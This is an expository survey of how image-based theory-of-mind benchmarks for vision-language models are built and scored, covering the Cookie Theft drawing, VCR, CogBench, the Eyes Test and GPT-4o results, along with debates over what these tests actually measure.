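# Image-based tests of theory of mind in multimodal models: emotion, intention, causes and social relations

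## What the tests ask a model to infer from a picture

In image-based tests of theory of mind, researchers ask a computer model questions about pictures of people to find out whether it can work out what those people feel or want, how they are related and what led to the scene. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others feel, want, intend, know or believe. Nobody can see beliefs or intentions, so people have to infer them from what they see or hear, such as a face, an action or a remark.

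The models under test are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. An item is one question with its picture and any answer options. For example, an item might show a kitchen with an overflowing sink and ask why there is water on the floor. The options might be that the woman at the sink forgot to turn off the tap, that a pipe burst, that a child spilled a bucket, or that somebody has just mopped. If the first option is correct, the other three are distractors, the wrong answers in a multiple-choice item. The answer key is the set of answers that count as correct. It usually comes from human annotators, who look at the pictures and record what they think is happening. The chance rate, the score expected from random guessing, is 25% with four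 options and 50% with two, so a score of 55% is well above chance on four-option items but only slightly above it on two-option items.

Research on machines uses the term "theory of mind" more loosely than this vocabulary suggests. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that the field has mostly built and tested models without first defining the ability rigorously. As a result, image benchmarks often put questions about family ties and physical causes next to questions about feelings. Even questions about causes differ in whether they involve theory of mind, since a burst pipe can be explained without reference to anyone's mind, while the explanation for a tap someone forgot to turn off depends on what that person was attending to.

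### The Cookie Theft drawing

The overflowing sink comes from a real picture, the Cookie Theft drawing. It belongs to the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a clinical test for aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage). *Is Your Image a Good Storyteller?* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2025) dates the test to 1972. *Spatio-Semantic Graphs From Picture Description* (Ambadi, Basche and colleagues, 2021) describes a black-and-white line drawing of a kitchen. A woman stands at the sink with the dishes while water runs onto the floor. Behind her, a boy on a wobbly stool is getting cookies from a jar, and a girl stands beside him. A curtained window looks out on a yard.

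A viewer can more or less point to all of that in the drawing. The usual account makes four separate inferences beyond it when it says that a mother is too preoccupied to notice that her son is stealing cookies and that the tap she left on has flooded the floor.

The first concerns a social relation. The drawing doesn't label the woman as the children's mother. Viewers infer that she is from the ages of the three people, the domestic setting and their own knowledge of who tends to be in a kitchen with two children. The same drawing could show an aunt or a babysitter.

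Saying that the boy is stealing makes a claim about his intention. Song, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Cognitive Evaluation Benchmark of Image Reasoning and Description*, point out that "stealing" means more than "taking", since it implies that he acts without permission or knowledge. They infer that the two children are stealing from four details: the mother is busy with the dishes, the boy is on a stool behind her, the girl is shushing him, and he is fetching cookies from the jar. No single detail is enough, because if the mother were watching him and smiling, the boy would just be getting a cookie.

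The mother's preoccupation is a mental state. Her turned back is weak evidence for it, because people often have their backs to children. The spilling water is much better evidence, because it is right in front of her and she does nothing about it.

The last inference is the cause of the flood. A running tap and a full basin explain the water physically, but "she left the tap on" also attributes it to a particular person's lapse. This inference depends on the previous one, because her inattention explains both the wet floor and the children's opportunity to steal. A viewer who misjudges her state of mind is therefore likely to get the rest of the story wrong too.

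### Recognition and inference

Recognition here means identifying what is in the picture, such as the woman, stool, water and jar. Inference means concluding something the picture does not show, such as a motive or a family tie. Clinicians value the drawing largely because descriptions of it can reveal the ability to infer as well as to recognize.

They certainly use it a great deal. Cummings (2019), in *Describing the Cookie Theft picture*, writes that it dominates clinical settings more than any other picture description task. It is also part of the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale, which, according to Berube, Nonnemacher and colleagues (2019), in *Stealing Cookies in the Twenty-First Century*, doctors use on nearly every acute stroke patient in the United States. The instruction is plain. In the protocol of DementiaBank, a research archive of recorded speech, the examiner says: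 "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture." The examiner does not ask about feelings, motives or family ties, so a speaker who mentions them has volunteered them. (A multiple-choice item is quite different in this respect, because the question itself announces that there is a motive to find.)

Healthy speakers tend to connect the events in a picture, while speakers with cognitive impairments tend to list what is there. Song, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with transcripts from a healthy man of 75 and a woman of 66 with probable Alzheimer's disease. The man explained that the children were stealing cookies because their mother was not paying attention. The woman did not mention the theft, and called the mother a "lady". *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes a patient known as Case AA, whose speech was fluent but impoverished.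 In part of one description, Case AA said, "She's washing dishes, the sink is overflowing with water," without linking the two events causally or identifying the woman beyond "she". *Picture This*, a review of how people process stories in moving images and in language, reports a similar pattern in the narratives of patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, which omit the characters' motivations and give a sequence of actions with few clear causal links.

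These examples are well chosen, and the contrast is less clear in larger samples. Ambadi and colleagues analysed 1,349 transcripts against a list of 23 things a speaker might mention. After adjustment for age, education and gender, unimpaired speakers mentioned an average of 13.1 and impaired speakers 11. The impaired group also repeated itself and jumped around the picture more. These differences are real but modest, and they concern how much people mention and in what order more than whether they infer anything.

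Berube and colleagues found a far larger gap using an updated, coloured version of the drawing, in which the mother is outside mowing over the flowers while she talks on her phone. Fifty healthy speakers produced an average of 33.5 distinct pieces of content, compared with 7.2 for speakers with aphasia after a stroke and 13.3 for speakers with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that gradually destroys language. But someone with aphasia may understand that the boy is stealing and be unable to find the word, so a thin description does not prove a failed inference. The healthy speakers presumably also left out things they understood. Forty-seven of them mentioned washing the dishes and 33 said "mother" or an equivalent (12 said "woman" or "lady"), but only 19 said that anyone was distracted or failing to notice something.

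A test in which people choose an answer avoids much of this problem. *Inferential abilities based on pictorial stimuli in patients with right hemisphere damage* (Ribeiro and Radanovic, 2014) compared 50 right-hemisphere stroke patients with 75 healthy controls. Every participant first had to score in the normal range on naming pictured objects and on a check for visual neglect. They then looked at drawn scenes and picked, from several other drawings, the one that best completed each story. In one scene, a boy with toothache comes crying to his mother, and the correct drawing shows her taking him to the dentist. Six of the thirteen scenes called for a logical cause or consequence. Controls with at least nine years of schooling averaged 5.1 correct out of these six, against 2.6 for patients with similar schooling. Among people with four to eight years of schooling, controls averaged 4.0 and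 patients 1.3.

This is the best evidence here that inference can fail when recognition succeeds, since the patients could name objects but still chose the wrong outcome. It is not conclusive, because the patients' naming scores, though normal, were slightly below the controls' (13.5 against 14.3 out of 15), so some of the gap may come from seeing or attending less well. The effect of schooling among healthy people also suggests that inferring a story from a picture depends partly on learned knowledge.

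A vision-language model may list everything in a scene without understanding the story. The CogBench benchmark, which Song, Wu and colleagues modelled on the drawing, therefore scores these two abilities separately. A more crowded picture does not always require more inference. Song, Pang and colleagues had annotators rate 2,946 images for the richness of both their contents and their story, and found that some sparse images had an interesting story while some crowded ones had hardly any.

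The two abilities are sometimes hard to separate, even in this much-studied drawing. Ambadi and colleagues describe the woman as drying dishes and the girl as holding out her hand for a cookie. Song, Wu and colleagues describe the woman as washing dishes and the girl as shushing her brother. A hand near a face is visible, but calling the gesture "shushing" attributes a purpose to it.

### What a still image leaves out

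A still image doesn't show motion, speech or earlier events. The boy with his hand at the jar could be putting cookies back. The mother may have told the children a minute earlier to help themselves, or the tap handle may have broken and she has given up on it. These stories all fit the drawing, but viewers reject them because they need extra assumptions, whereas the mother's distraction alone explains the flood, the unguarded jar and the unsteady stool.

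The right answer to an item of this kind is therefore the best available explanation of the scene. A viewer can count the children directly but has to infer this explanation, and further evidence could overturn it. If the picture is a drawing, the woman never had a state of mind against which to check the answer.

Sometimes two explanations of a picture are both reasonable. Ambadi and colleagues write that the mother works "absentmindedly", and *Automatic speech analysis can predict loneliness*, which used the drawing because it prompts people to talk about mental states, says that she is daydreaming. Song, Wu and colleagues call her busy. If she is busy, her attention is on the dishes, but if she is daydreaming, it is elsewhere. The overflow makes daydreaming more likely, because someone concentrating on the sink ought to notice it. Still, if a test item offered both "busy" and "daydreaming",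 a defensible answer would be marked wrong.

Which explanation is best also depends on what viewers know about households. Berube and colleagues commissioned their new version partly because people describing the original kept commenting on its stereotyped roles, with a woman in an apron doing the dishes and minding the children. Song, Pang and colleagues add that the drawing does not work well in other cultures. Inferring that a woman at a sink is a mother relies on a pattern of family life that holds more often in some times and places than in others.

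Text and video tests supply some of the information that a still image lacks. In the classic text test, Sally puts an object in a basket and someone moves it while she is away. The reader must say where she will look for it, which four-year-olds tend to get right (Bloom and German, 2000). The reader learns who saw what from the text and doesn't have to infer it from a scene. Video can show what a person did earlier. In an example from *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 134 videos and 600 two-option questions, a woman named Emily has walked past a wine glass without picking it up, which makes it more likely that she is looking for a cupcake. A single frame of her walking through the kitchen would not be enough to tell what she wants.

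### The parts of a test

Each part of an image-based test can fail separately. The picture, question and distractors have to turn an open-ended scene into an item with one right answer. Depending on the item, the model must infer an emotion, an intention, what another person can see or believe, the cause of a scene, its next event, or a social relation. The answer key and scoring method then convert the model's replies into a number.

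A model can score high for the wrong reasons. It may have answered from the words alone, or relied on a visual cue that has little to do with the people's minds. After checking for both, researchers still need to assess construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure.

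## How a scene becomes a question with one right answer

Several stories fit the Cookie Theft drawing, but a multiple-choice question can have only one right answer. Test builders therefore have to decide which pictures to use, what to ask, whose reading of the scene counts as correct and which wrong answers to offer. Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) and CogBench differ greatly in these choices. VCR has about 290,000 questions on film stills, while CogBench has 2,577 questions on 251 pictures chosen to resemble the Cookie Theft drawing.

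### Film stills and crowd-written questions

In *From Recognition to Cognition*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) took VCR's pictures from clips of more than 2,000 films. They sampled each clip at one frame per second, noted where the shot changed and kept the middle frame of each shot. An object detector then outlined the people and objects in each frame and gave each a tag, such as "person1" or "dog1", so a question can refer to "person1" instead of "the woman on the right".

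Many film frames show very little, so the researchers filtered them. One researcher labelled 2,000 frames as interesting or not, and the team trained a simple classifier on those labels, using only the number of people and the number of other objects in each frame. They used it to pick the first 72,000 images. For the last 40,000, they trained a neural network on crowd workers' ratings, and its inputs also included the image itself. The first filter probably removed some frames that would have suited questions about minds. Many quarrels and confessions on film involve just two people, and Zellers and colleagues give an example of a frame that the filter rejected as boring because it contained two people and no other detected objects.

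Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote one to three questions about each picture. They gave each question an answer and a rationale for that answer, and earned 22 cents for the set. Some workers began inventing detailed stories only loosely connected to the picture, so the researchers made everyone rate each answer as likely, possible or unlikely. This helped, and the researchers didn't use the ratings for anything else.

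The workers also saw captions describing the clip, which the tested models do not get. The captions helped them write about what would happen next, but some answers may depend more on the plot than on the picture. This problem is probably not widespread, because when groups of five other workers answered 200 of the questions, their majority choice was correct 91% of the time. However, people can also reach a right answer by ruling out the other options.

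One VCR question is why person1 is pointing a gun at person2. The correct answer is that person1 and person3 are robbing the bank and person2 is the bank manager. The wrong answers are that person1 wants to kill person2, that person2 has done something to upset person1, and that person2 is person1's daughter, whom person1 wants to protect. A second set of four options gives possible reasons for the correct answer. The right reason is that person3 is standing beside what looks like a bank vault in the background, waiting for someone to open it. One of the wrong reasons is that robbers sometimes hold a gun in the air to get attention, which is true enough but is not evidence that this is a robbery.

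Researchers can score such an item in three ways. In Q→A, the model gets the question and picks an answer. In QA→R, it gets the question with the correct answer and picks a rationale. Chance is 25% in both cases. In Q→AR, the model must pick both the right answer and the right rationale to score, so chance is 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%.

Only some VCR questions concern theory of mind. Zellers and colleagues sorted the questions by keyword and found that 38% asked for an explanation ("why", "how come"), 24% concerned an activity, and 8% contained a mental-state word such as "feeling", "thinking" or "upset". The 8% is an undercount of questions about mental states, since the question about the gun is a "why" question and its answer attributes a plan to two people. Still, an overall VCR score combines questions about mental states with many others.

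### Adversarial matching

Writing three wrong answers to every question would have been expensive, so Zellers and colleagues reused correct answers from other questions, a method they call adversarial matching. Each answer appears four times in the test, once as the correct answer and once as a wrong answer to each of three other questions, so its wording alone gives no clue to whether it is correct.

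The difficulty is choosing which answers to attach to which question. A distractor from a random film would usually be absurd, while one that fits the question too well might be correct. The method gives every pairing of a question with another question's answer a weight:

$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{rel}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log(1 - P_{sim}(r_i, r_j))$$

Here $q_i$ is the question, $r_i$ its correct answer and $r_j$ the candidate distractor. $P_{rel}$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the candidate is a valid reply to the question. $P_{sim}$ is another model's estimate of the probability that the candidate and the correct answer mean the same thing, or that one implies the other. The number λ sets how heavily similarity counts against a candidate. Both logarithms are zero or negative, so good distractors have weights close to zero.

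Suppose the question is why there is water on the kitchen floor, and the correct answer is that the woman forgot to turn off the tap. One candidate, "a pipe has burst", has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. Another, "she left the water running", has a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, the burst pipe scores ln 0.6 + ln(1 − 0.1) = −0.62, and the paraphrase scores ln 0.8 + ln(1 − 0.9) = −2.53. The method therefore ranks the burst pipe above the paraphrase, which would have given the item a second correct answer.

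Zellers and colleagues had workers solve 100 items at each of several settings of λ and chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, where the workers got roughly 90% right. With λ at 0.1, the result in the example reverses, and the paraphrase wins with −0.45 against −0.52 for the burst pipe. The two tie when λ is about 0.13. However, a classifier may well be almost certain about a real paraphrase. If the similarity were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the paraphrase would score −0.68 and lose, though it would still win with λ at 0.01, the setting used for rationales. Lowering λ makes the test harder for machines partly by letting in options that people also confuse with the right answer.

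In each of three rounds, the method assigns one distractor to each question, using every answer once, so that the sum of all the weights is as large as possible. If each question instead received its three highest-weighted candidates, a vague answer such as "he is angry" would turn up in many questions. In the second and third rounds, $P_{sim}$ is the candidate's highest similarity to any answer the question already has, so the distractors also differ from one another.

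A recycled answer may mention a person5 who isn't in the new picture, so a program replaces the tags with ones from that picture. This sometimes produces nonsense such as "person1 is kissing person1", which should get a low relevance score. The researchers also sorted answers into separate pools for female pronouns, male pronouns and neither. Otherwise a model could reject "she is late" just because the question was about a man.

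No value of λ ensures that a distractor is wrong for the picture, because both language models work from text alone. The procedure checks only that the distractor differs in meaning from the correct answer. One VCR item asks what person1 would do if she caught person2 and person3 whispering. The keyed answer is that she would switch their seats, but one distractor is that she would look concerned and ask what was funny, which many teachers would do.

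### CogBench: from annotated clues to questions

Song, Wu and colleagues chose CogBench's pictures by hand, mostly from the image-sharing site Pinterest. Each picture had to tell an interesting story, support several chains of reasoning from visible clues to conclusions, and be simple enough, with few enough subjects, for the story to stand out. The last requirement is nearly the opposite of VCR's first filter, which favoured frames with more people and objects.

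Annotators, mostly students aged 18 to 28, listed what was in each picture and then wrote premises leading to a conclusion. In one picture, a boy runs towards a woman with both arms out while she bends down and puts her hands on his forehead. She is in a dress, the man beside her is in a suit, and the two are walking out. The annotated conclusion is that she is stopping the boy from following them. The instructions required a premise for every conclusion, so the annotations record which clues each answer depends on.

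The annotators sorted their inferences into eight kinds, which gave rise to the following numbers of chains and questions.

| Kind of reasoning | Example of a conclusion | Chains | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special time | It is a festival | 47 | 86 |
| Location | The scene is near a school | 179 | 220 |
| Character | The man is a police officer | 106 | 162 |
| Character relationship | The woman is the children's mother | 263 | 317 |
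| Event | The children are stealing cookies | 701 | 658 |
| Event relationship | The sink overflows because she left the tap on | 425 | 402 |
| Next moment | The officer will reprimand the boy | 107 | 135 |
| Mental state | She is daydreaming | 417 | 597 |

Three people annotated each picture. The researchers generally kept the inferences that at least two annotators had made, added others that seemed reasonable, and discarded pictures that the three had understood very differently. This makes the answer key more reliable, but discarding those pictures also removes the scenes in which people's behavior is hardest to interpret, so the test is probably easier than everyday life in that respect.

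GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then turned the annotations into four-option questions. It was given the written description and the chains of reasoning, encouraged to invent false clues for the distractors, and asked to make the correct option about as long as the others. The prompt's example is a picture of a man reading a newspaper in a phone booth on a cold, windy day. One question is what he is doing there. The answer is sheltering from the wind, and the distractors are making a phone call, reading a book and avoiding someone. This is a decent item because "making a phone call" is the obvious guess without the picture.

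The other example question is why we can tell that the man is seeking shelter for warmth. Its four options combine windy or raining weather with a phone booth or a newsstand, and in all four he is smiling and reading a newspaper. A model can answer correctly just by recognizing that he is in a phone booth and that it isn't raining. So although the question is phrased as being about the man's reasons, the distractors make it a test of recognition.

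The researchers corrected the questions by hand, fixing wording that favoured the right answer and distractors that were too easy to rule out. They also used ChatGPT to flag questions that a reader could answer without the picture. The finished test has 2,577 questions, about ten per picture. It is less varied than that total might suggest, because a model that misreads one story can lose several points.

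### Several questions about one picture

Some benchmarks ask several questions about the same scene, which makes scores on different abilities easier to compare. If a test of emotion uses close-ups and a test of intention uses crowded streets, a gap between the two scores may only mean that the streets were harder to see. *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* (2025) presents Omni-Perspective, a benchmark that derives questions at five levels from a single real-world image. Its more than 2,200 items cover three concepts, ordered by a human theory-of-mind hierarchy, and ten finer grades of difficulty. Across 61 models, the results followed the human order except on level-2 perspective-taking, which is working out how something looks from another person's position, rather than whether that person can see it.

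The picture stays the same, so its quality cannot explain the exception. But the wording and the distractors change from level to level, so a difference between levels could reflect how well written the options are.

*Visual Room 2.0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks six questions about each of 350 pictures, ordered from perception to interpretation. The lower-level questions cover things like colours, objects and the overall scene, and the higher-level ones cover emotion, sarcasm, intention, causes and social relations. The researchers could therefore check whether models that perceived a picture correctly also understood it. When a model answered every perception question about a picture correctly, it still failed 28.6% of the interpretation questions. Its accuracy at each interpretation level was at most 1.3 percentage points higher than usual.

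Li and colleagues conclude that understanding does not depend causally on perception. This conclusion is too strong, because the most common perception questions were about attributes such as colour and shape, and a model can name the colour of a coat but miss the glance that explains the scene. A better test would ask about the clues needed to answer the higher-level question, and CogBench's annotated premises would supply those clues.

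### Where the pictures come from

Film-makers arrange scenes for an audience to follow, so film stills show many motives that are easy to read but are less like ordinary life. Zellers and colleagues warn that film data is highly biased against women and minorities, and recommend against deploying models trained on VCR in the real world. A model may also recognise a famous scene and answer from the plot. Illustrators have even more control than film-makers, because they can include every clue the story needs and nothing else. The household stereotypes in the Cookie Theft drawing also came from its illustrator's choices.

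There is usually no record of what the people in real photographs felt. Li and colleagues took their photographs from four Reddit forums for sad, happy, humorous and sarcastic posts, and kept only posts in which the poster had expressed an emotion or attitude. But this is the poster's attitude, and a sarcastic caption under a picture of a smiling man doesn't reveal how the man felt.

Photographs from the public web may also be in a model's training data. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used only openly licensed material and wrote new questions about it, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that a model has already seen a given picture.

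Real scenes can provide a factual answer key. In *Spot The Ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the ball from 150 frames of football, basketball and volleyball, filled the gap with an image generator and laid a grid of 60 cells over each picture. The viewer has to work out which cell held the ball from the players' gaze and posture. Nobody has to write distractors or vote on the answer. But the camera tends to follow the ball, which biases the answers towards the centre. The middle quarter of the grid held 36% of the ball's cells in football and 56% in basketball, so guessing near the centre improves the odds of being right. The task is also hard for people, who chose a correct cell only 19% to 34% of the time, compared with roughly 4% for random guessing.

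Simple constructed scenes offer the most control. In three-dimensional software, a researcher can turn one figure's head without changing anything else, and the geometry determines who can see what. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that the faces, dialogue and settings of naturalistic material let models use social cues as shortcuts. One of its tasks uses a tabletop on which another viewer sees fewer blocks than the model does. Such pictures also require the model to infer who saw what, whereas a story may state it, as *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out. But these scenes support only a narrow range of questions, since blocks on a table reveal very little about embarrassment or family ties.

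Image generators can offer as much control over a scene as drawing does, at very little cost, but they are poor at producing unusual scenes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports rejection rates consistent with generators favouring familiar attributes and arrangements, though ambiguous and low-quality images also count towards those rates. This could matter a good deal for theory-of-mind tests, since a generator asked for a woman ignoring a flood may well show her looking at it. The study also passed its real pictures through the image generator to give them the same look as the altered ones, since a model could otherwise learn to tell the two apart by texture.

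*MindWorldBench* (2026) tests video-generating models with both found and generated pictures. Five experts first mapped how a situation, a person's perception, beliefs and desires, and the resulting action fit together, and two other experts had to approve each map. The test pairs the same picture with different mental states, and the model has to generate the behaviour that matches each one. The final set has 744 cases on 372 pictures, selected from more than 2,000 candidates. Its builders avoided identifiable frontal faces, which protects privacy but removes most evidence from facial expressions.

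### Where the wrong answers come from

People who write wrong answers tend to leave patterns that make those answers easier to spot. When asked for a sentence that contradicts another, for example, they often use a negation. Zellers and colleagues measured this bias by giving a language model only the answer options, without the question or the picture. On four video tests with human-written distractors, it scored between 33.8% and 45.8%, where chance was 20%. On VCR's recycled answers, it scored 27.6%, where chance was 25%. Recycling therefore removes nearly all of this bias, but it does not remove clues in how an answer fits its question. When also given the question, the same model reached 53.8% without the picture.

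Model-written distractors can stay much closer to the scene than recycled ones, as the phone booth example shows, and they cost little. However, if people write the right answers and a machine writes the wrong ones, a model may learn to tell them apart by their style. CogBench partly avoids this because GPT-4 phrased all four options. But Song, Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which are closely related to GPT-4, and its phrasing may have given them an advantage.

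A model can also do some of the checking. *MoGround* (2026) describes general picture questions that a model answers three times, with the picture alone, with the caption alone and with both. A question is kept only if the three answers show that it depends on the intended source. The model has to guess when it cannot tell, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so running the check once will misclassify some questions.

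Another approach keeps the options and changes the picture. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes training data in which an image editor alters one object or attribute so that a distractor becomes true and the original answer false. The edit succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts. A model that ignores the picture cannot get both versions right, because the words are identical. In the Cookie Theft drawing, for example, an editor could make the mother watch the boy and smile. Image editors can also make unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture, so *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks out the region that should change and requires enough change inside it and very little outside. A person still has to check that the new smile looks indulgent and not sly, because a check on pixels cannot establish this.

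Each of the roughly 1,600 items in *VAGUE* (2025) pairs an ambiguous remark with an image from the speaker's viewpoint, and what the speaker means is clear only from the image.

Guo and colleagues used no distractors. People wrote each question, a reference answer and a list of points that a correct reply must contain, and models answered in their own words. Reviewers rejected an item if a close-up of the relevant part of the picture would make the answer obvious, if it required expert knowledge, or if they could not agree on the answer. Of 3,466 items, 1,164 passed the first round of review, 559 the second and 522 the third. Free answers are much harder to guess. The strongest model got 2.4% of the still-image items right without seeing the pictures, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

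The benchmark covers physical and spatial reasoning as well as social understanding, and 288 of its 522 items use still images. Only five of its 51 theory-of-mind items use still images. The other 46 use video because, as Guo and colleagues put it, "an intention reveals itself over time".

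## Emotion from eyes, faces and whole scenes

Still images suit questions about emotion better than questions about intention, because a face or a posture can show a feeling in a single moment. However, a question such as "What emotion is in this picture?" could be about what a person shows, what that person feels or what the viewer feels. Suppose a photograph shows a mother on a railway platform, smiling and waving as her son leaves for the army. She looks happy but may feel afraid, and the picture may make a viewer sad. If an item offers "happy", "afraid" and "sad", the right answer depends on which meaning is intended.

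Each meaning needs a different kind of answer key. Researchers can establish a person's apparent emotion by asking observers. To establish what the person felt, they need that person's own report, which is usually missing. For evoked emotion, they have to ask viewers how the picture makes them feel. The picture doesn't need a person in it, since a painting of a stormy sea can frighten people.

Theory of mind is mainly about what other people feel, but almost every answer key discussed below records what people show or what viewers feel. These three can differ. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, Han and Gratch (2025) point out that people can look happy while feeling bad. They deliberately study apparent emotion because it affects how people treat each other, whether or not it matches what the person feels. A model that reads apparent emotion well therefore has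 a useful skill, but it may still not notice the mother's dread.

### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the current version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, in 2001. Each of its 36 items shows a black-and-white magazine photograph cropped to the area around the eyes, and the test-taker picks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The correct answers go beyond basic emotions and include "despondent", "preoccupied", "flirtatious" and "sceptical". Random guessing gets nine right on average.

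Researchers have used the test in more than 1,500 studies, mostly to compare groups of people or to measure individual differences in social ability. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024) ran the test twice each on OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. ChatGPT-4 got 26 and 27 items right, against an average of 26.2 in a British sample of 122 adults. Bard got 10 and 12, which was not significantly better than guessing.

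Both chatbots also took a written test about how people would feel in short scenarios. Each scored 97 out of 100, while averages in a French sample were 56 for men and 59 for women. Bard could evidently write about feelings, so its difficulty on the Eyes Test was with the pictures, and skill with emotional language was not enough to pass. The study was a small pilot, and ChatGPT-4 changed its answer on only two items between its two runs, so the second run added little information.

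### Upside-down eyes and new faces

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, did better than people on the Eyes Test. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) gave the test to 51 adults and ran GPT-4o on it 25 times with the pictures upright and 25 times with them upside down. People find inverted faces harder to read, and psychologists take this as a sign that people normally process a face as a whole instead of feature by feature. The researchers tested whether GPT-4o had the same difficulty.

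GPT-4o beat the human participants on upright eyes but did worse than them on inverted ones. Inversion lowered accuracy by about 15% for people and by more than 50% for GPT-4o. It reduced the odds of a right answer by a factor of about two for people and nearly twelve for the model.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o had seen the test before. The Eyes Test is so widely cited that its photographs and answers may well have been in the training data, and a model that remembered the upright pictures might fail to recognise them upside down. Strachan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a test that Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024) had just introduced in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*. The MRMET has 37 colour photographs of people of different races, uses easier words than the Eyes Test, and bases its answers on the mental state that each person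 posed. This time 400 adults took part, and GPT-4o completed 200 runs in each orientation.

The pattern was the same on the new test, which appeared online in April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Memorisation is therefore much less likely than with the original test, but Strachan and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that the dates rule out exposure during training. Thousands of people had taken the new test before its publication, so the pictures were already in circulation in some form.

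On the inverted multiracial faces, GPT-4o scored below the 25% chance rate, so something in the inverted eyes must have led it towards particular wrong words. For example, when GPT-4o misread a "threatening" face, it chose "angry" if the face was upright but systematically chose "scared" if it was upside down. People who misread the face tended to choose "angry" in both orientations, and "scared" was their least common error.

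To measure how far the errors clustered on one wrong word, Strachan and colleagues ranked the three distractors from most to least often chosen and fitted this curve:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda x}}{e^{-\lambda} + e^{-2\lambda} + e^{-3\lambda}}$$

Here $x$ is the distractor's rank (1, 2 or 3) and $P(x)$ is its share of the errors. If λ is 0, each distractor gets a third of the errors. If λ is 1, the most-chosen distractor gets 67%, the second 24% and the third 9%. GPT-4o's errors were more concentrated than people's in both orientations, even when it was compared with groups of 200 people chosen to match its accuracy.

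Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o processes these faces in a fundamentally different way from people. The inversion results support this better than the concentration of errors does. Two hundred runs of one model are more like one person taking the test two hundred times than like two hundred people, so repeated errors are to be expected. However, OpenAI warns in its documentation that its models have trouble with rotated images, so some of the drop for inverted faces may have little to do with faces. Upside-down pictures of chairs or bicycles would have been a helpful control.

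GPT-4o was also more accurate on White faces than on non-White ones, while the human participants' accuracy did not differ significantly. It's unclear how general this gap is. The gap does not appear in the abstract of the journal version by Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026). In a different study with White, Black and Korean faces, ChatGPT-4o performed consistently across the groups, according to a vendor's summary (OwnYourAI, *Evaluation of cross-ethnic emotion recognition capabilities in multimodal large language models*).

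In a larger comparison, *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) tested GPT-4o in February 2025 and compared its scores with existing data from 17,680 people on the original test and 9,295 on the multiracial one. Without any worked examples, GPT-4o averaged 89% on the original test, compared with 71% for people. On the multiracial test, it averaged 81%, compared with 62% for people. Ten worked examples raised its scores slightly, but not significantly. GPT-4o scored higher than the low-, middle- and high-scoring groups of people, although some people got all 36 items on the original test right, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs.

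Akben and colleagues then scored the most popular answer to each item among groups of people and among repeated runs of GPT-4o. On the original test, five people voting together reached 93%, and groups of 30 were almost perfect. Voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 90% in a single run to about 93%. On the multiracial test, 90 people reached 92%, while 90 runs of GPT-4o stayed at about 82%. Voting helps people more because their different mistakes tend to cancel out, while runs of the same model mostly repeat the same mistakes. This fits the concentrated errors that Strachan and colleagues found.

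GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. They do show that a model could already beat the average person on the Eyes Test in 2024.

### The dispute over the Eyes Test

Whether that is impressive depends on what the test measures, which psychologists dispute even for people. In 2024, Higgins and colleagues reviewed 1,461 studies that used the test. They looked for six kinds of evidence that the scores were valid, including whether people got similar scores when they retook the test and whether the scores agreed with related measures. They found that 63% of the studies reported no such evidence, and the results reported in the rest often indicated low validity.

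Only 13 of the 1,461 studies had examined whether the 36 items measure one thing. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) checked this in nine existing datasets of 558 to 9,267 people. If a single ability underlies the answers, people who get one item right should be more likely to get the others right. Factor analysis tests whether one hidden quantity, called a factor, can account for the correlations between the items. An item's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor explains. With a loading of 0.3, the factor explains only 9% of the variation.

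Many items fell short of even that, with 12 of the 36 loading below 0.3 in the middle dataset of the nine and 24 in the worst. A standard measure of fit, which should be above 0.95, ranged from 0.46 to 0.86. Two other measures looked acceptable in seven of the nine datasets, but they are worse at detecting a poor model when items are weakly correlated, and the typical correlation here was only 0.12.

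Higgins and colleagues also tried dividing the items into positive, negative and neutral mental states, as at least 170 studies have done, but the fit was only marginally better. When they derived the groups from the data in five of the datasets, they found no consistent pattern. For example, "accusing" fell into the mostly positive group in two datasets, the mostly negative group in two others, and neither in the fifth.

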